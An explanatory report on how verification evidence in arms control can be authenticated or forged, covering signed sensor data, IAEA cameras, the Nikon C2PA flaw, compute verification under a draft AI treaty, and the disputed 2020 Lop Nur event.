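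The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, has a worldwide monitoring network and many members who need to trust its data. Sandia recommended public-key signatures for such a network in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, because with a shared secret key, every member that could check the data could also forge it. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos also wanted to authenticate the commands sent to each station, so that nobody could disable it with a false order, and to keep recent data at the station as a backup.

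Unprotected sensors are vulnerable to tampering. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) described a Greek team that interrupted and falsified data from networked seismic sensors. The test-ban organisation sends its data over encrypted links, which makes the data very difficult to alter in transit. But this protection ends once the data arrives, while a signature stays with the record so that an outsider can check it years later.

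### Messages hidden in a signature

The host also needs to know that the monitor's sensor is sending only the agreed data. Reading the data is not enough to confirm this, because Simmons found that a digital signature can contain a hidden message.

Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so the same record has many possible signatures. Someone who rigs the sensor can choose among them to convey information. Simmons showed that a signature in Taher ElGamal's widely known scheme could carry as much hidden information as the open message. The host would see a valid signature and have no practical way to detect the hidden part.

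This mattered for a plan under President Carter to move 100 American missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union would not know which silos to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent one signed bit showing whether a missile was there. The Soviets could then have counted the missiles, but they were not supposed to learn which silo each message came from. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, since they can represent 1,024 numbers. A rigged sensor could have hidden them by trying random numbers until one put the right ten bits into the signature, which would have taken about a thousand attempts on average. The United States never carried out the plan. A host can avoid the problem by insisting on a scheme in which each record has only one valid signature, as in basic RSA.

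### The IAEA's cameras and seals

According to an older IAEA article, nuclear facilities had over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The cameras, first deployed in 2010, have three layers of cryptographic protection and sit in containers that reveal tampering.

*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, 2014) describes a camera that signs each image close to the light sensor, before the data leave the camera's container. An inspector can later confirm that the image came from that camera and has not changed. Someone who gains access to the cable outside the container can destroy the images but cannot replace them without being caught.

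Sandia has applied the same principles to an electronic seal for tracking treaty-limited items. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) lists three requirements: the device must sign all data at the source, give each message a number one higher than the last, and destroy its secret key if anyone opens the casing. Inspectors need the numbering because a valid signature on one record does not show whether others are missing. If message 4,017 follows message 4,015, they know that one has disappeared. They can also use the numbers to detect an old recording of a quiet room resent as new.

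Inspectors must also be sure they have the right public key. If someone at the facility substitutes another key when inspectors install the camera, that person can forge images that pass the check. Inspectors need their own record of which key belongs to which device, just as they record the seal numbers on physical samples.

### Trusting equipment that the other side built

The state that builds a device could hide a function in it. To let the other state check, the builder could supply ten supposedly identical devices, from which the other state chooses one at random to use and dismantles the other nine. A single rigged device would have only a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen, and if the builder rigged two or more, at least one would be among the nine dismantled. This works only if dismantling a device would reveal the hidden function, which is hard to guarantee with modern chips.

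Researchers are also looking for ways to detect tampering without taking a device apart. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on differential fuzz testing, which involves giving radiation detectors many varied inputs and looking for differences in how they respond. The IAEA involved independent third parties in assessing its camera suppliers, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014).

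The host worries instead that monitoring data will reveal legitimate secrets. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys* describes a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from authentic equipment, signs the data and passes them to the host. The host can then remove sensitive parts before forwarding the rest. In general, a system can allow this by signing small pieces of data separately, so that removing one leaves the other signatures valid. But a guilty host could also remove the incriminating part, so the treaty would have to limit what the host may remove, and inspectors should treat an unexplained gap as a reason to visit.

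### In front of the lens

A camera will correctly sign any picture it takes, even if someone has placed a photograph of an undisturbed storeroom in front of the lens. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledged that cryptography cannot detect this. They suggested using several cameras, some of which can see one another.

They also proposed shining spots of light into the room at unpredictable times and checking that the spots appear in the images. A forger with an old recording would not know the position or colour of the next spot. In a laboratory test with four coloured light sources, a blue spot on a toolbox was visible even in a bright room. The demonstration was promising, but they had not yet automated the detection of the spots or worked out how to vary their number and position.

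### C2PA and the Nikon certificates

Camera and software companies have adopted signatures for ordinary photographs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an industry standard for signed records of an image's origin and edits. A camera that follows the standard signs each new picture and information about how it was made. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Viewers check the signatures using certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular camera or program.

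Nikon (2024) announced that the technology would make photographs from its Z6 III camera easier to verify. The company launched the service on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the photographer Adam Horshack showed in early September that a function for combining exposures could defeat it. The camera would put a valid signature on a combined picture even if part of it came from an unsigned image.

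PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that Horshack later obtained a valid signature for an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. The camera had signed a picture it had not taken, so he did not need to break the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The suspension only stopped people from installing new certificates. Nikon could not fix the problem on its own, because revocation works only if the software that checks an image also checks whether its certificate is still valid. Other checking sites continued to accept the false images, according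 to heise online's *Photo news*.

Revoking all the certificates also removed the confirmation from genuine pictures. If a worker at Norland's factory had photographed the nerve agent line with one of these cameras, the government could have cited the flaw to dismiss the picture in a compliance dispute. The signature alone could not have ruled out that the worker had exploited the flaw.

Baldwin and colleagues' 2014 paper cited a 2011 news report that hackers had cracked an earlier Nikon verification system. Safeguards cameras have an advantage over consumer cameras because they need fewer functions that combine or edit pictures, and because inspectors can examine the casing.

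| What a valid signature does not show | How it could mislead | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| That the scene was real | Someone stages an accident and photographs it | Witnesses, physical samples, another camera |
| That the sensor received genuine input | Someone puts a picture in front of the lens or feeds data into the device | Unpredictable light signals, sealed casings |
| That the key was safe | Someone copies the key or tricks the device into using it | Keys that never leave the device and that it destroys if opened |
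| That the set of records is complete | The host deletes the incriminating images | Numbered messages and copies held elsewhere |

### Do satellite operators sign their images?

Commercial satellite operators do not seem to sign their images routinely. The people who checked Russia's MH17 images and Iran's pictures of American bases compared them with other images rather than verifying a signature. The European Union's Copernicus programme, which runs Sentinel-2, does publish signed records of its image files' hashes, which let users confirm that a file has not changed since the archive recorded it.

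Signing images on the satellite would be better than signing them on the ground, because it would also protect them from tampering by ground staff. But operators correct and compress the raw data before publishing a picture, and each change produces a new hash that the original signature doesn't match. They would have to keep the signed original and add a signed record of each step, as C2PA does for photographs. The operator's government might still control the satellite and its key. A signature on Russia's images would have helped mainly by fixing their dates when they were recorded, before anyone in Moscow had a reason to change them.

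### Records that must last for decades

A dispute can outlast the cryptography that protects its evidence. For example, the Soviet documents on the Korean germ-warfare charge appeared about 45 years after officials wrote them. In 1979 Sandia announced a circuit board for signing seismic data, and one of Sandia's early boards used 256-bit numbers, about 77 digits long. Within a decade, mathematicians could factor numbers of about that length with hours of supercomputer time. Anyone who factored the number used by such a board could have fabricated seismic data showing an explosion, dated it 1980 and given it a valid signature.

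Factoring has continued to improve. In February 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a test number of 250 digits. Many systems now use RSA-2048, whose numbers have about 617 digits and are much harder to factor.

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that Brotz preferred for monitoring devices. A mathematical weakness could break a scheme even without one. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but adopting them does not protect signatures that devices have already made.

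If someone breaks a signature scheme, old signatures still verify, but they no longer show who made them. A signed record's value as evidence then depends on whether anyone can prove it existed before the break. A signed image from 2020 that the IAEA, Norland and its accuser have all stored since then remains good evidence. One that first surfaces in 2035 from a single government's files would be little better than an unsigned picture. A guilty state could also claim that an intelligence agency had secretly broken the scheme years before anyone announced a weakness. This would be hard to disprove, since agencies do not usually publish such discoveries.

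Verification bodies could prepare for this cheaply by giving all their members the hash of each day's records, which is only a few dozen characters long. To replace a record later, a forger would have to find a false one that produced the same hash. Cryptographers expect good hash functions to withstand quantum computers, and one of NIST's new signature standards, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on them. Storing full copies in several countries would protect the records even if that expectation proved wrong.

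They should also sign old records again with a newer scheme while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Using two schemes with different mathematical foundations would be safer, because new schemes can fail too. SIKE, a key-exchange method that NIST was considering as a standard, had survived several years of expert review before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an ordinary computer in 2022. Its designers acknowledged that it was insecure.

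Equipment changes more slowly than software. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* projected that the IAEA would need new cameras from 2025 onwards and would use each for at least ten years. A camera installed in 2027 could still be signing images in 2037, so inspectors need a secure way to replace its signature scheme without replacing the camera.

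## Fabricating evidence of prohibited AI training

Signed sensor data could also help enforce a treaty on AI, but no treaty yet limits the computing used to train a model. An accusation that Norland has broken such a limit is therefore hypothetical, but it can be based on the rules in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That treaty would stop governments and companies from developing artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

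The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any above 10²² FLOP. Companies have already trained models with more computation than the ban would allow. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

### What a forger could gain from the draft

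Article II of the draft treaty treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article XII lets a member with "credible evidence" of such an attempt take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A forger would therefore have to fake only the size of a training run, without any evidence that it was meant to produce superintelligence. The draft does not define "credible evidence".

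An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for accusers to wait for a ruling. But Article XII doesn't require them to wait, or to let anyone check their evidence, before they attack. Members should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but they can skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A forged log of a training run days from finishing would make the situation look like one of these.

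Under the draft, an attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but need not include the evidence. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and can call for sanctions if it was not. The draft sets no deadline for this review, and the consensus rule would probably let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

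The high stakes make even a weak forgery useful. Suppose a government believes that ignoring a real superintelligence project would be 20 times as bad as bombing an innocent country's data centre. If its only options were to ignore the suspected project or bomb it, it should bomb once the probability of guilt passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. A forged dossier could raise the probability that far without being very convincing.

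However, governments can usually inspect first. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so a single run slightly above it would probably not have been an emergency in 2025. But this safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

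A forger could also benefit without any use of force. The Council can order extra monitoring or make a country give up hardware. Even an inspection that clears Norland might show the United States and China how its data centres work.

### A thousand chips for a month

The draft's unit of computing power is the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of that rate:

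989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

10²⁴ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A run at the limit would therefore take 1,000 chips about 29 days. An H100 uses 700 watts. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 1.4 megawatts for all 1,000 chips.

| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power | What an outsider might see |
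|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2,900 | 100 | 0.14 MW | A 12-metre container |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, usually visible from space |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 140 MW | A site that is very hard to hide |

The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which assumes about 1 kilowatt per chip. It cites a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. The paper cautions that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

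A false charge is easier to refute if the alleged training run is large. A 140-megawatt site needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in commercial satellite images, so if Norland has no such site, other governments can confirm this without its help. A 1.4-megawatt site could be in any of thousands of ordinary buildings. The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, which 100 chips could do in a month. If governments lowered the limits each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would become even harder to detect the smallest violations or to show that none had occurred.

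### The dossier against Norland

Suppose that Norland has declared one data centre with 5,000 H100s. A rival claims that Norland secretly put another 1,000 in a warehouse and used them in March for a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP. The rival's dossier contains a leaked training log, chip shipping records, a thermal image of the warehouse, an insider's statement and readings from sensors inside the building.

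A training log is a file in which software records the speed, errors and progress of a run. A checker can start by testing whether the log's numbers are consistent and physically possible. A log would fail this test if it implied that 1,000 H100 chips each performed about 2,300 trillion operations a second for five days, which is more than an H100 can do even with less precise 8-bit numbers. The log should also record hardware failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, so a run of 700,000 chip-hours should have about 14. A log with none would be suspicious, although better equipment might fail less often.

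A careful forger can make a log internally consistent, so the checker also needs evidence from outside the log. Members must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance, along with its code and data, so the technical body could search its files to see whether someone had copied and relabelled a declared run. If saved copies of the model came with the log, the checker could repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the results. A match would show that someone had done the calculation, but not that it was Norland.

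The shipping records are easier to test. Under the draft, each member keeps a register of its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and updates it every 90 days. Members must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body can demand custody records for transfers. A checker would look up the serial numbers in the register and in the manufacturer's sales records. If the supposedly hidden chips are in the declared data centre, and custody records show that they were there throughout March, the accusation about the warehouse fails.

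Worldwide totals cannot show that Norland lacks the 1,000 AI chips in the charge, because many more chips than that would remain untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The 1,000 chips in the charge are only 0.1% of that million.

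The thermal image would prove little even if it were authentic. Almost every country has a commercial building that gives off 1.4 megawatts of heat, and the accuser chose which one to photograph, so the image is about as likely to exist if the accusation is false as if it is true (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Besides checking for signs of fake imagery, investigators would compare the image with the building's electricity records. A training run uses power day and night, so a load that fell every evening would count against the accusation. A steady load would not confirm it, because refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily.

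The insider should get the vetting that Curveball did not, and inspectors could compare the statement with what they find inside the warehouse.

The treaty's own monitoring devices would be in declared data centres, so any sensor readings the accuser has from an undeclared warehouse must have come from an insider or an intelligence agency. They would not carry a digital signature from a treaty device, and the checker would have no independent proof of where they were recorded. If the readings came from a declared site, the checker could verify the signature and look for missing records, but power readings might still not reveal what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes telling training from permitted work by power use alone as difficult.

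The five items may support one another only because the same forger made them. A better test is to check one item against data that the accuser did not supply. A failed chip often halts a whole training run, so if the log records 14 breakdowns, the warehouse's electricity use should have dropped at those times. If the utility's meter shows all 14 drops, and the accuser had no access to the meter data, the log is very probably genuine. If it shows none, the log is probably false, unless Norland altered the meter data. A neighbouring country's grid operator could not settle this, because 1.4 megawatts is too small to notice in cross-border flows.

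### How an innocent Norland could clear itself

The quickest way for Norland to answer the charge is to open the warehouse to inspectors, which it could do without waiting for the Council. The draft allows 24 hours before a challenge inspection, during which officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site. If inspectors would find chips, wiring or cooling equipment 90% of the time when the charge was true, finding nothing would lower a 50% probability of guilt to 9%.

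This works less well if the alleged run ended months ago. Computing leaves no residue like the uranium particles at Turquzabad, and a finished model can be copied onto a few disks. If Norland has had time to empty the building, and inspectors would have only a 30% chance of finding traces of a real run, finding nothing would lower the probability of guilt only to 41%.

The accuser might also claim that the run took place in the declared data centre. Norland could answer with compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Norland would keep a record of what its chips did, let others verify it, and show that the recorded work left too few chip-hours for a violation.

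Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. They could visit or direct a live video tour, choosing where the camera goes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such video tours as relatively established. Norland's 5,000 declared chips provided 145,000 chip-days over 29 days. The alleged run would have used 29,000 of them, so verifying that other work used more than 80% of the total would seem to leave too few for it.

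That figure depends on the assumed speed. Chips can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues treat 50% of the maximum rate as realistic but optimistic. At that speed the run would take only 11,700 chip-days, and Norland would have to account for 92% of its chip time. A run 100 times larger would need 1.17 million chip-days, eight times what the data centre had that month, so the chip count alone would disprove such a claim.

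Dates matter just as much. If the accuser said only that the run happened last year, Norland would have to account for over 99% of 1.8 million chip-days. A verification body should therefore require accusers to state when and where the alleged run took place. Otherwise an accuser could keep changing the charge as Norland disproved each version.

To verify Norland's account of its work, inspectors need records that Norland could not have invented after the accusation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a device that computes a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while Norland keeps the data. When a dispute arises, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which go to a secure facility for checking.

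The hashes would stop Norland from replacing the data later and an accuser from inventing incriminating traffic. Passive optical splitters let each side watch the device's output, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Inspectors would not have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding one. If 0.01% were false, the chance would fall to 27%. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes the method practical for very large sites.

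The secure facility could also rerun some of Norland's declared work to see whether it produces the recorded results. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes doing this on isolated computers at the monitored site. These computers would release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed on, so the inspectors would learn whether the work matched its description without seeing the model or the customers' data.

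### What Norland could not prove

These records cover only sites that inspectors know about. Suppose nine in ten cheating governments would use a hidden site. Perfect records from Norland's declared data centre would then lower the probability that Norland is guilty only from 50% to 47%, because such records would be almost as likely if Norland were guilty as if it were innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out with full confidence if a government tries to hide them. If inspectors find the warehouse empty, the accuser can say that the chips are in another one.

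No government can prove that it has no chips hidden on its territory. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that how much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number followed from the science. An opponent of an AI treaty could present every imaginable hiding place as proof that the other side might be cheating.

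Much of the equipment that could clear Norland does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that states could evade monitoring on or beside the chips until there is substantial progress. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have not tested their complete device in practice, although they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that monitoring data centres could become possible within a few years of serious effort. If a treaty came into force sooner, an innocent state would have to rely mainly on chip counts, inspections and staff interviews.

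Secrecy could also stop Norland from using evidence in its favour. The same data centre might serve its intelligence agencies. Daley warns that even summary records can reveal how quickly a country could expand its computing power, especially if a rival stores them and later analyses them with better AI. Suppose a guilty state would refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent one with military secrets 60% of the time. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but many governments would probably treat it as a confession.

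Daley proposes monitoring that separates information about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what leaves the site. This would also make a false charge less attractive as a way to spy. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

Honest mistakes could do as much damage as forgeries. Cankaya notes that a record may fail a check because of cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning. A full system would screen millions of pieces of work a day, and even one million daily checks with an accidental failure rate of one in a million would produce 365 false alarms a year. An accuser could then present a malfunction as proof of prohibited training without forging anything.

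Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and having both sides agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations to follow a failed check. The proposal leaves open how those investigations would distinguish error from malice. Until someone works that out, a failed check should justify further questions rather than sanctions or an attack.

### Inspections that no government has to request

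In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a global network that would monitor data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern could automatically trigger an inspection, without any state having to accuse another. They argue that governments have historically avoided requesting challenge inspections of states with a powerful ally.

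This has clear advantages over the draft treaty when evidence may be false. A dossier alone would not trigger the automatic process, and neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection. An innocent state might also find it easier to admit inspectors if their visit did not imply an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a permanent international inspectorate because governments would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political. The draft instead relies heavily on separate American and Chinese efforts, and either government, or one of its allies, could have forged the evidence.

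False data can still set off an automatic trigger. Governments and companies would supply some of the network's information, partly through voluntary reports, so inspectors would need to know who supplied the data behind an alarm and check the data against another source. Some inspectors would also need to be able to recognise a fabricated training log, and people with that skill could be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

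The proposal does not specify how sensitive the network should be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts. If the network assessed 30,000 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger 3,600 needless inspections a year, more than the roughly 3,000 verification activities the IAEA carries out annually. Inspectors could reduce that number by first asking for an explanation or a video tour. Setting the threshold at 10 megawatts would reduce it much further, but the network would then miss a 1.4-megawatt warehouse, and a charge like the one against Norland would again depend on leaked files and informants.

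## Which evidence is hardest to forge

A charge against Norland based on leaked files and informants would rest on the two kinds of evidence that are easiest to fake. Four questions help to compare them with other kinds of evidence. What access does a forger need? How many independent parties must the forger deceive or corrupt? Must the evidence obey physical laws in ways that other people can check? Can investigators collect it again? The table lists the kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to forge.

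| Evidence | Access the forger needs | Parties to deceive or corrupt | Physical laws others can check | Can investigators collect it again? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | A few genuine samples at most | The recipient | Almost none without a paper original | Rarely | A well-researched text can pass every test |
| Testimony | A person willing to lie | The questioners | Only where it predicts something visible | Yes, while the informant is available | The informant may never have seen the events |
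| Published image | A real photograph and editing software | The viewers | Shadows, weather, features on the ground | The place, but not the day | The original file is often missing |
| Third-party commercial records | The files of several companies | Supplier, bank and shipper | Quantities must match real goods | Yes, until the companies delete them | They show a purchase but not its purpose |
| Signed sensor data | The secret key, the device or the scene in front of it | Every key holder, or nobody if the scene is staged | Depends on the sensor | No, but the sensor keeps recording | A signature cannot show that the scene was real |
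| Inspectors' samples | The site before the visit | Several laboratories, or nobody if the material was already there | Isotopes and chemistry | Often, until someone clears the site | Custody cannot show how the material got there |
| Multi-station network | Stations in many countries at once | Many governments and outside scientists | Arrival times, strength and shape of waves | No, but anyone with the records can analyse them again | The signal may be too weak to identify its cause |

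### Why this order, and when it changes

Documents are the easiest evidence to forge because a forger can send one anonymously from anywhere. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, points out that AI has made text, images and audio easy to fake. An informant, however, still has to turn up and answer questions. A published image has to agree with other pictures of the same ground. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors* that many government and commercial satellites now observe the same sites frequently and in different wavelength bands.

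Commercial records rank above images only if investigators collect them from the companies. An invoice supplied by the accuser is no better than a leaked document. Signed sensor data and inspectors' samples are almost equally hard to forge. Samples rank slightly higher because several laboratories can test the same material, and because anyone tampering with them needs the right substance as well as access to the site.

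This ranking can change with the circumstances. A signed letter on paper of the right age is harder to fake than a satellite picture posted on social media. An informant's description of an unpublished feature of a building is better evidence than either if inspectors then find that feature. In a country where the state controls the banks and the shipping company, one official might be able to alter all the commercial records. Digitally signed data rank last if a forger has the signing key, and samples rank well below commercial records if an interested party collected them. A monitoring network loses much of its advantage when only one good station records the event.

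### The network that listens for nuclear tests

The best protected evidence in arms control comes from the International Monitoring System, run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. In February 2026, the system had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). It records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and tests the air for radioactive material. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

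An underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. Compressional waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and cover roughly 8 kilometres a second at distances of several hundred kilometres. Shear waves move the rock from side to side and cover about 4.5 kilometres a second. A station 724 kilometres away would record the compressional waves after 90 seconds and the shear waves after 161. Analysts can use the gap between the two arrivals to calculate the distance to the explosion, which puts it somewhere on a circle around the station. Circles around two stations usually cross at two points, and a third station shows which is right.

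*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the network does this. Software looks for a sudden rise in each station's signal by comparing its average strength over a short period with the average over a longer one. It then searches for a place, time and magnitude that would explain the arrivals at many stations, and analysts review the result. The agreed margin for each arrival time is two seconds. Any point on the continents should eventually be within about 2,200 kilometres of at least three of the 50 primary seismic stations.

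A government that wanted to fake an explosion under Norland would have to insert a false signal into the data from each station at the right moment. An error of ten seconds at one station would put the event 80 kilometres too near or too far, and the circles would no longer meet. The signal would have to weaken with distance, and the shape of the wave would have to suit the rock along each path. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres, so the false wave would also have to cross the sensors in the right order. The stations send their data continuously, which leaves little time to forge it. Even then, seismometers run by universities and national agencies outside the network would show that nothing had happened.

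Hiding a real test is easier. A state can set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Much of the energy then heats and pressurizes the air in the cavity, as the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) explains, so less reaches the rock. The state doesn't need to alter the seismic data, because they accurately record a weak signal.

### The American charge against China

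On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first time the US had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. The speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), contained no data.

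In a statement the same day, the network's operator, the CTBTO (2026), said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. It added that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 450 miles (724 kilometres) away. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO then confirmed that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level,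 and these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. This is consistent with the CTBTO's first statement, which concerned only events with the characteristics of a nuclear test.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, which pushes outwards in all directions. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one high-quality station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

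Seismologists can do much better with a larger event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, studied a magnitude 4.8 event near the same test site and found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. Each unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2022 event shook the ground roughly 100 times as much as the one in 2020.

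Small events are also common there. Kitov estimates that the network's catalogue for the region is complete only above about magnitude 4. He searched data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for weak signals resembling known events, and found 30 possible events in a large area around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. This makes an industrial blast more plausible, but he did not examine the 09:18 signal, and most of the events he found were in places with a history of activity. Two of the busiest places were near the corners of the search area, whereas the CTBTO locates the disputed events near the middle.

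### An explosion is not necessarily a nuclear one

On 23 February Yeaw called the event a "probable explosion". He said the signals indicated a single blast and were not typical of mining, according to SpaceWar. He estimated the yield at 10 tonnes if the explosion was nuclear or 5 tonnes if it was conventional, so by his own figures conventional explosives could have produced the same signal. Yet on 17 February he had said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that a nuclear chain reaction had taken place, the Lokmat Times reported. Seismometers record ground motion, which cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or conventional.

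The estimate of 10 tonnes also assumed the explosive was in direct contact with hard rock, but the United States accuses China of using a cavity. In experiments cited by Kitov, tunnel-like cavities weakened the signal from chemical explosives by a factor of about 5 to 10, which would imply a real yield of 50 to 100 tonnes. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences put the reduction for cavities in rock at a factor of 20 to 40, which would imply 200 to 400 tonnes.

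In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, Rombach (2026) argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test.

Rombach also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, so if they are accurate, a collapse cannot explain the second signal. But NORSAR could not determine the position precisely, and the error could be large enough for both signals to have come from the same place. Rombach calls the available evidence inconclusive.

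CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. China has dug tunnels and built roads at the site, but Rombach notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites. The construction is therefore only weak evidence that China is testing.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. It did not need to claim that anyone had forged the seismic record, because the record is compatible with its denial. The published data are modest evidence of an explosion and almost no evidence that it was nuclear. The United States may have better evidence that it has kept secret. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, infers this because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed the accusation, but their silence is weak support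 for that inference.

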